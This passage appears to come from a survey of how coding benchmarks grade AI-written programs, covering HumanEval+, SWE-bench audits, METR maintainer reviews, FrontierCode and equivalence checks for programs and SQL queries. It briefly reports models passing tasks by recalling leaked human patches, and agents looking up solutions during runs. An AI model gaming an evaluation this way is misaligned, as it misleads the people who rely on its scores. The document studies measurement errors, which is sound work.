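*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to HumanEval. One HumanEval problem is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed all of HumanEval's tests but failed when Liu and colleagues used [6, 8, 1] for both lists.

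Their system, EvalPlus, generates such inputs automatically. For each problem, ChatGPT was given the reference solution and some existing tests and produced about 30 new inputs. A program then altered these repeatedly, for example by adding 1 to a number or by removing, repeating or replacing an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the reference solution on each new input to get the expected output. For 83 of the 164 problems, Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions that filtered out invalid inputs.

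The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, up from a reported 9.6 in HumanEval. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored 71.3% on the original tests, behind ChatGPT, but overtook it on HumanEval+ with 67.1%.

Liu and colleagues also selected much smaller suites from the new tests, which allows a comparison of the methods above:

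| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| HumanEval plus tests chosen for coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| HumanEval plus tests chosen to catch mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| HumanEval plus tests chosen to catch other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Adding about four well-chosen tests per problem exposed most of the errors that hundreds of tests did. Coverage was the least useful criterion for choosing tests, so the 99% average branch coverage that BigCodeBench, another code benchmark, reports is weaker evidence of thorough testing than it seems. The most useful criterion was whether a test caught real errors from other models, but a new model might make different ones.

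Liu and colleagues also had to rewrite HumanEval's faulty reference solutions. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error.

### How many accepted programs are wrong

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* measured false accepts by hand. For each of three benchmarks, the researchers randomly chose 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem. The programs were wrong for 30% of the problems from HumanEval, 60% from APPS (a collection of contest and interview problems), and 62% from an early version of the researchers' own dataset, CodeContests.

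They then added tests by altering existing inputs, keeping a new test only if 30 correct human solutions gave the same output, and dropped problems that had too few tests. These steps raised the average number of tests per problem from 12 to 204 and cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong to 4%. However, 46% of accepted programs were still wrong or too slow, because few of the new inputs were large enough to expose a slow algorithm.

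These percentages are shares of accepted programs, not of wrong programs, so they depend on the model as well as the tests. The model was weak by today's standards, and for CodeContests the researchers drew a million samples per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. On HumanEval, GPT-4's drop in pass rate under EvalPlus suggests that about 14% of its accepted programs were wrong, roughly half the small model's rate.

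More recent benchmarks still have this problem. On *OJBench* (2025), a set of contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests increased. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. Of these programs, 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones failed LeetCode's tests.

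*Precise Debugging Benchmark* ran a similar comparison on repaired programs and got a much lower figure. Models fixed faulty LiveCodeBench programs, and LeetCode rejected only 4 (1.9%) of 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. The paper attributes this to repairs starting from almost correct programs, which leaves less for a weak suite to miss. This is plausible, since three of the four rejected repairs rewrote much more of the program than necessary. The figure for repairs therefore doesn't contradict the higher ones for programs written from scratch.

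Some wrong programs pass even expert-written test suites. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder, a contest site, had accepted. Coding agents (language models that can run programs and revise their work) wrote new tests for 106 problems after seeing only the problem description and one correct solution. A submission counted as wrong only if it disagreed with a consensus of accepted solutions on an input that met the problem's rules. One agent exposed 589 wrong submissions, or 2.9%, and five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4%. These figures are minimums, because all five agents may have missed other errors.

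Other sites invite users to find such errors. *Beyond the Verdict* uses 1,046 submissions that passed the Universal Online Judge's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) sends programs to established contest sites rather than writing its own tests, because good suites are hard to build.

### Tests written by language models

A language model can write complete tests, with both inputs and expected outputs, or only the inputs. Ma and colleagues found complete tests unreliable. They asked models for 50 tests per problem, and many were invalid or had the wrong expected output. The valid ones often caught less than 60% of known wrong submissions. The models' own programs also passed these tests easily, probably because the models overlooked the same cases when writing both.

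It is safer to have a model write the test inputs and a trusted solution compute the outputs. Ma and colleagues improved on this by also showing the model correct and incorrect human programs, so that it could target mistakes people make. The resulting suites caught 90.6% of wrong submissions. But they caught every known wrong submission on only 32.6% of problems, because a problem can have dozens of submissions and missing one is enough to exclude it from that count.

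Yang and colleagues tested whether models could write an input that exposes a particular faulty program. The best model in 2025 succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 93.3% for two human experts on a smaller sample. The model exposed 52% of programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow.

The agents that Xie and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better on a related task. Each agent's suite caught 92–93% of submissions that AtCoder had rejected for errors other than slowness. The official tests caught 94% when rerun under the same conditions. On 41 recent Codeforces problems, 50 inputs from an agent caught 95% of known wrong programs, while the suites that *CodeContests+* generates caught 81%. These figures are relative, because a program counted as wrong only if at least one of the compared methods had exposed it.

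Being able to run code seems to matter as much as the model. Xie and colleagues compared an agent with a single request to the same model, using 50 inputs from each. The agent's inputs caught 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 67% for the single request's. An agent can see when an input breaks the rules and correct the input, though it also uses more computation.

*AetherCode* (2025), another contest benchmark, reports that its tests pass every correct solution it collected and fail every incorrect one. This is a demanding standard, but tests that meet it can still miss errors that don't appear in any of the collected solutions.

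### When tests reject correct programs

Many false rejects come from how outputs are compared. A program may print "Yes" where the test expects "YES", or add a space at the end of a line. Decimal numbers are another common cause. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which fails an exact comparison with 0.3. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* ignores letter case and spacing and accepts decimals that differ by less than 0.00001. The paper found no wrong program that passed because of these allowances.

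Whether a test should ignore the order of a list depends on the task. If a task asks for the common elements of two lists in any order, a test with the reference output [2, 3] should also accept [3, 2]. The evaluator can allow this by sorting both lists before comparing them. But sorting would have hidden ChatGPT's error in the HumanEval problem, where the task required sorted output. Tasks that allow a wider range of outputs need a checker program.

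Time limits can also cause errors. A strict limit may reject a correct program that runs in a slow language or on a busy computer, while a generous one accepts inefficient algorithms. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a LiveCodeBench problem where an efficient program failed because the sandbox lacked a library it used, and a slow program passed although it would probably have timed out on LeetCode.

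Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the tests. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on coordinating several calls to a model, found that LiveCodeBench's test runner mishandled one common way of reading input in Python. Each call for the next line returned the first line again. Of the programs that read input this way, 86% failed, compared with 18% of the others.

Fixing this bug raised scores by 0 to 12.6 points, depending on how often a model wrote such programs. Four of the 100 problems also had several correct answers or needed a tolerance for decimals, and grading them properly raised scores by at most another 3 points. With both corrections, Qwen3.8-27B, using the paper's coordination method, rose from 84.4% to 92.4% and overtook a single call to Claude Fable 5, which rose from 87.4% to 90.4%.

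Tests can be wrong. Across the five agents in the AtCoder study, Xie and colleagues confirmed 906 real errors but discarded another 1,094 apparent ones because every input that triggered them broke the problem's rules. An evaluator who adds generated tests without checking them could therefore reject many correct programs.

A test may also require something the task never mentions. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports an audit of a code benchmark that found 28 cases of such tests and 59 cases of tests too weak to reject wrong programs. The auditors repaired both kinds and regraded the same programs. The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, though some models' scores changed more than others. An unchanged average doesn't show that the original tests were sound, because false accepts and false rejects can cancel out.

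### What a pass establishes

A single failed test proves that a program is wrong if the input is legal, the expected output is the only correct one and the test runner works. Passing shows only that the program gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs, in that environment and within the time limit. This proves the program correct only if the tests cover every possible input. A function of two true-or-false values has just four inputs, so four tests can cover them all, but a function that takes a list of numbers has far too many to test.

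The probability that a passing program is correct depends partly on which model wrote it. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and one in ten wrong ones. If a strong model writes 100 programs and 90 are correct, 91 will pass, and 99% of those will be correct. If a weak model writes 100 programs and only 10 are correct, 19 will pass, and 53% of those will be correct.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) evaluated programs that a small model with 7 billion parameters wrote for difficult contest problems. Only 18% of the programs that passed the tests in TACO, a widely used training dataset, were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed a stronger set of tests.

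## Test suites for changes to real software

Programmers often change existing software, so newer benchmarks give a model an entire project and ask it to fix a bug or add a feature. The best known, SWE-bench (2023), grades each change with tests from the project's history, which the developers wrote for a different purpose.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A programmer who fixes a bug submits a pull request, which contains a patch (a set of edits to the project's files) and often new tests. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the project.

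For each task, the model receives the text of an issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It has to write its own patch without seeing the human patch or the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that decide the result:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass with the human patch. They check whether a patch fixes the bug.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass with or without the human patch. They check whether a patch has broken anything else.

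Suppose a calendar program accepts 31 June as a date. A FAIL_TO_PASS test could enter 31 June and expect an error, while a PASS_TO_PASS test could confirm that the program still accepts 30 June. If F and P are the two sets of tests, the check on a patch p is

C(x, p) = 1 if every test in F and P passes on the patched project, and 0 otherwise.

A test belongs to F because one particular patch makes it pass. The developer who wrote that patch wrote the test to confirm their own change, sometimes after a long discussion with the maintainers that the model is not given. The developer had no reason to allow for every other patch that would have fixed the bug. SWE-bench therefore indirectly compares the model's patch with a single reference answer.

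In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the reported issue is that a function ignores an argument named `copy`. The developers decided to retire the argument, so their test requires a warning with specific wording, including the version in which `copy` will disappear. A patch that makes `copy` work would fail this test, as would a patch that gives the same warning in different words.

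The tests can also be too lenient. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this subset of SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human author changed. They cite a study in which researchers ran the project's whole test suite and found that some patches that passed these tests broke other parts of the project.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

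OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task. They rated the clarity of the description and the fairness of the tests from 0 (no problem) to 3, and OpenAI excluded any task that received a 2 or higher from even one developer. The developers flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. Overall, OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest.

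GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty. This suggests that many of the excluded tasks were unfair rather than just hard.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure in announcements of new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

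The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team verified any flaw the engineers found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for the best model or a human.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
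|---|---|---|
| Tests require a specific implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests require features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, has a test of the strict kind. Pylint can draw diagrams of a program's classes, and in the issue a user asks for these diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable declared as `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`.

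The human patch did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

This name does not appear in the issue. A model could put the same code in a function called `read_type_hint`, or add it to an existing function, and produce the right diagram. Python would still stop with an error at the import line and run none of the tests in the file, so the patch would fail without its diagrams being checked.

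The tests for a task from sympy, the computer algebra program, require features the task description doesn't mention. The description concerns the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the description, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17² both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

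A model can fix the missing-root bug by checking whether p divides a. But the original pull request also dealt with two other issues and extended the function to composite values of p, such as 15. The benchmark's description covers only the missing root, while its tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

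### A ceiling below 100%

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they are impossible to pass without knowing the human solution, and the other 418 are sound, a model that writes a correct patch every time will score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, about 13 tasks lower.

The ceiling is approximate. A model might pass some of the flawed tasks by guessing a function's name, which would raise the ceiling. The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those tasks can be passed, but their tests could still reject a correct patch that takes a different approach from o3's, which would lower the ceiling for other models. We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because unfair tasks are more common among tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

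An earlier estimate, made by Brand and Denain for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, was much lower, with 5–10% of tasks flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave about 10%.

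Brand and Denain tried to be strict but found flaws in only 35% of the hard tasks they examined. OpenAI's audit had more reviewers for each task and covered more than three times as many tasks, so its figure is probably better. The two samples also differ, since o3 must have failed some tasks that other systems solved. Both teams agree that the flaws are concentrated in the tasks that models fail, which are also the tasks on which the leading models differ most.

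### How leaked solutions help

A model can pass a test that requires an unstated detail if it saw the human solution during training. SWE-bench's projects are public, and developers commonly train models on public code. According to Brand and Denain, half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from the web framework Django.

In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark.

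OpenAI then tested for leaks more widely. It gave GPT-5 the description, human patch and tests for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in its questions. All three of the models questioned reproduced the human patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification number. These examples show that solutions had leaked, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks affected.

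A remembered patch may be good, so accepting it is not necessarily a false accept. But the same tests reject equally good patches from a model that hasn't seen the solution. Suppose two models write a correct patch for all 500 tasks, but only one remembers the details that the 82 flawed tasks require. The model that remembers them scores 100% and the other scores 83.6%, although they are equally good at fixing bugs. The strict tests and the leaks are therefore worse together than either would be alone.

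### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from public and private projects. OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder cases of leakage in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete human patch from it. The recommendation lasted five months, until OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too in July 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) confirms the date.

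OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Coding agents then investigated each of these by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

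Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some broken ones. As in the earlier audit, the flaws included overly strict tests and tests for requirements missing from the description. Some descriptions also pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also counted tests that make a task too easy because they cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass.

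Pass rates on the 731 tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. Even a model that passed every sound task must have passed some broken ones to reach 80.3%, and their share of the whole benchmark is at least

80.3% + 30% − 100% = 10.3%,

or about 75 tasks. The minimum is 7.7% if we use the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4% if we use the engineers' count. The true figure is higher if the model failed any of the sound tasks.

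A model can pass a broken task without remembering the solution, because weak tests let incomplete patches through. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding these tasks lowers the minimum to roughly 4–5% of the benchmark. On the remaining tasks, the model passed despite overly strict tests or a missing or misleading instruction. It may have worked out what was needed from the surrounding code, guessed it or remembered it.

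Memorisation is a realistic explanation for at least some of them. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a warning about memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Ganhotra mainly objects that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task after either audit, so other evaluators can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

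### What maintainers would merge

Tests also leave out much of what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which high-scoring models often wrote patches that human maintainers would not accept.

In the experiment that METR reported in March 2026, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, and the others maintain Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, without being told which patches came from people and which from models.

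Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They would have merged only 68% of these. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

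They gave three main reasons for refusing patches. Some patches didn't properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The first two kinds are false accepts by the tests, but a badly written patch can still do everything the issue asked for. As models improved, some of the progress was a shift to less serious faults. Claude Opus 4 wrote fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but many of the additional passes had quality problems, and its merge rate was barely higher.

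The models had one attempt at each task and couldn't revise a patch in response to comments, as a human contributor usually would. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally run on a pull request. The gap is therefore good evidence that test scores overstate how often a first attempt is ready to merge, but weaker evidence about what an agent could achieve with feedback. Newer models may also do better.

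### Why the false-reject estimates differ

In the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that had failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They found that only one issue (3.7%) had a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the problems it audited had serious flaws.

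Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. OpenAI counted tasks with unfair tests or descriptions, and looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. The maintainers judged individual patches. If an unfair test rejects a patch that is also wrong, OpenAI's audit counts the task as flawed, but the rejection is still correct. Maintainers may also refuse a patch that OpenAI would call functionally correct if it is badly written.

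The 27 issues are also a small, non-random sample. Even if the sample were random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. So the 3.7% doesn't show that the benchmark's tests are fair, and the 59.4% doesn't mean that most rejected patches were good.

A higher rate of false rejects would narrow METR's 24-point gap without closing it. If a model failed the tests on 30% of tasks and maintainers would merge one in five of those failed patches, counting those patches would raise its merge rate by 6 points, or about 9 points after the adjustment.

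### FrontierCode

Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin, released the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026 to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the code works, the new tests the agent writes, the size of the change and the style of the code.

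A criterion is blocking if a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. Non-blocking criteria cover matters such as readability, which affect the score but wouldn't normally prevent a merge. If b₁, …, bₖ are the results on the blocking criteria (1 or 0) and r₁, …, rₙ are the results on all the scored items, with weights w₁, …, wₙ, we can write the score as

score = b₁ × … × bₖ × (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ).

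A patch that meets every blocking criterion and earns 70% of the weighted points scores 0.7. Failing any blocking criterion reduces the score to 0. FrontierCode also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that meet every blocking criterion.

FrontierCode can adapt its tests to the submitted code to avoid rejecting patches over names and wording. A language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, to make them compatible, and the tests then run as usual. In the pylint task, the model could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with the name the agent chose, and the tests would still check the diagram. This should prevent many false rejects, but it also adds a source of error, because a model that changes too much could remove the requirement that a faulty patch fails to meet.

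Another method is to grade the tests that the agent wrote. FrontierCode runs them on the old code, where they must fail. For the sympy bug, a useful test would call `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` and check that 0 is among the roots. This fails on the old code, which misses that root. A test of a case that already worked would pass on the old code, so it couldn't detect the bug. However, a test can also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as importing a function that exists only in the agent's patch.

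Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch, and writes a valid patch that differs from the reference. If the wrong patch passes or the valid one fails, the author revises the criteria. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has 81% fewer errors, but in one place this figure refers to false accepts compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another to all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks.

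Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

The reference solution differs from the project's original pull request in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the original pull requests had missed, including a security vulnerability, which they reported to the maintainers. This improves on SWE-bench, which treats whatever the project merged as correct.

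Scores fell considerably between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. In September, its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's coding model with a FrontierCode 1.1 score within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's, at a much lower cost. On the new version, SWE-2 scores about half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so the update does little to promote Cognition's model. Kimi K3, the model on which Cognition built SWE-2, lost almost exactly as many points and trailed SWE-2 by about 6 points on both versions, which gives little reason to suspect that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older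 tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* provides some outside scrutiny by reporting separate runs of 132 FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, with three attempts at each. These runs can confirm the scores, but they use Cognition's tasks and rely on its tools to detect agents that look up a solution. Artificial Analysis gives those attempts a zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a similar penalty in the earlier version for unfair use of the internet.

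When FrontierCode launched, Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks, because it wanted to keep them out of training data. This is sensible after what happened to SWE-bench, but it makes independent audits like OpenAI's much harder.

### Whether "would be merged" means correct

One FrontierCode task asks the agent to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wants one call to cover the whole message:

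```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream, the channel that programs use for warnings:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions currently print the same text in the same place, so they are semantically equivalent. But a blocking criterion requires the maintainer's version, so Claude's patch scores zero. A check based only on the program's output could not distinguish them.

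The case for the stricter standard is that someone will have to change this program later. Suppose a developer edits `LOG_WARNING()` so that warnings go to a file. With Claude's patch, the first line of each message would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. No test of the program's current output could reveal this problem, but an experienced maintainer could predict it. The task also asked for the function to handle every warning, so Claude's patch arguably doesn't fully follow the instruction. More generally, users who ask for a change to a project usually expect it to follow the project's conventions, even if they don't say so.

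The case against using maintainers' judgment as the standard is that maintainers disagree. All 47 human patches in METR's experiment had passed a real review, yet the maintainers would have refused about 15 of them. An admissibility function has to give one answer for each patch, but the maintainers' answer depends on who is asked and when. Some of the disagreement probably reflects changes in the projects since the original review. Much of it was also about details, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. But maintainers can refuse a patch over details, and on FrontierCode, failing a single blocking criterion reduces even a high score to zero.

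In FrontierCode, one maintainer writes the criteria for each task in advance, and other people review them. Every patch for that task is then graded against the same written standard, which makes the grading fairer and easier to repeat. Another maintainer of the same project might still have made a different criterion blocking.

Whether a maintainer would merge a patch is reasonable to measure, and it may matter more to a company choosing a coding agent than whether the tests pass. But that judgement covers both correctness and quality, so a low FrontierCode score could mean that a model's code doesn't work, or that it works but a maintainer would send it back. It would help if benchmarks reported separately how many patches fail a blocking criterion about behaviour and how many fail only on scope or style.

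## Equivalence checks for programs, database queries and formal statements

An equivalence check is stricter than a test suite, because it requires a program p to match a reference program r on every valid input:

C(x, p) = 1 if p(i) = r(i) for every valid input i, and 0 otherwise.

This would end the false accepts that come from weak tests, but nobody can carry out the check for all programs.

### Why no algorithm decides equivalence

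Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what it does, as opposed to how its code looks, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs behave like r and others don't, so no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker could decide this, so none can exist. Given any program M and input w, let A be a program that ignores its own input, runs M on w and then returns 0, and let B be a program that just returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when M stops on w, because otherwise A never returns anything. Checking whether A and B are equivalent would therefore determine whether M stops.

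The theorem only rules out a single method that works for every pair. Many particular pairs are easy to check, such as `x + x` and `2 * x` for whole numbers. Refuting equivalence is also usually much easier than proving it. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) explains that one counterexample is enough to show that two database queries differ, while a proof of equivalence has to cover all possible inputs.

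### Substitutes for programs

Differential testing runs both programs on many inputs and looks for one where the outputs differ. The reference supplies the expected outputs, but someone has to find such an input. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026) asks a language model to suggest one. In the paper's example, the task is to return the length of a string, and the programs `return len(s)` and `return 6` agree on "Banana". The model suggests "Apple", and running both programs confirms that they differ. A bad suggestion does little harm because running the programs shows that their outputs match. This check does not catch the error if the model wrongly declares two programs equivalent.

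Symbolic execution leaves the input as an unknown and works out what the program returns under each condition. Consider these two functions:

```
f(x): return 2 * x if x > 10, otherwise 0
g(x): return x + x if x >= 10, otherwise 0
```

The functions f and g both return 2x when x is above 10 and 0 when x is below 10. They differ only at x = 10, where f returns 0 and g returns 20. A random test would almost never pick this input from the four billion values of a 32-bit integer.

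Loops are harder to check because they can create unlimited paths through a program. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore compare programs only up to a fixed depth. This misses any difference that takes more steps to appear. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen add that symbolic execution tends to fail on tasks with complex rules about valid inputs.

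Some restricted languages have a complete procedure, meaning one that always stops with the right answer. For formulas that combine a few true-or-false values, we can check every combination of values. For basic regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, a program can turn each pattern into a machine with finitely many states and compare the machines. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to these languages because they can't express everything a general program can.

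Language models can also judge equivalence by reading the code. *EquiBench* (2025) tests this with 2,400 pairs of programs, some equivalent and some not. When a judge labels two programs as different, an evaluator can ask it for an input on which their outputs differ, then run both programs on that input. This would catch many of the mistakes that Bouchard and colleagues found, where a judge labeled programs as different even though they behaved the same.

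### Comparing database queries

In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns a question into a database query in SQL. The best-known benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, store a reference query for each question. Suppose the question is "Name the highest-paid employee". One query finds the highest salary and returns everyone who earns it:

```
SELECT name FROM employees
WHERE salary = (SELECT MAX(salary) FROM employees)
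```

Another sorts the employees by salary and returns the top row:

```
SELECT name FROM employees
ORDER BY salary DESC LIMIT 1
```

The two queries agree on a database without ties and differ on one with a tie for first place.

| | Database 1 | Database 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's salary | 90 | 90 |
| Ben's salary | 80 | 90 |
| Cleo's salary | 70 | 70 |
| MAX query returns | Ana | Ana and Ben |
| LIMIT query returns | Ana | Ana or Ben |

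The MAX query is the reference. The next table shows the verdicts of three checks on the LIMIT query and on a copy of the MAX query with the sides of its equals sign swapped.

| Check | LIMIT query (not equivalent) | Swapped MAX query (equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact query match | fail | fail |
| Execution on Database 1 | pass | pass |
| Execution on both databases | fail | pass |

Exact query match compares the text of the queries, so it rejects equivalent queries that are worded differently. Execution accuracy compares the queries' results on one database and accepts queries whose results match there by chance. Using several databases corrects both errors in this case, but only because one of the databases contains a tie.

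Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built such databases automatically. They made an average of 94 near-misses of each reference query, for example by replacing "age >= 34" with "age > 34" or deleting a condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each layout and kept a database only if it distinguished the reference from a near-miss that no previously kept database had distinguished. This left an average of 42 databases per query, which together distinguished over 99% of the near-misses from the reference.

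Zhong and colleagues used these suites to measure the errors of older checks on 21 systems submitted to Spider. Execution on Spider's original databases wrongly accepted an average of 6.5% of queries, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. Spider's official check, which compared the parts of the queries regardless of order, wrongly rejected an average of 2.6% of queries even after some corrections, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. These rates assume that the suites' verdicts are correct. Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that the suites had accepted and the official check had rejected, and found that all 100 were equivalent to the reference.

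Random databases can miss rare coincidences. One near-miss query went undetected because it differed from its reference only when a dog's age was exactly the average. Ties are just as rare when salaries are drawn at random from a huge range, so our example needs a database deliberately built to include them. The generator in *SQLoom* (2026) creates ties by copying existing rows under new identification numbers, and it also shifts values to just above or below the limits in a query. BIRD ignores repeated rows when it compares results, so the copied employee would also need a new name to separate our two queries there.

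### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

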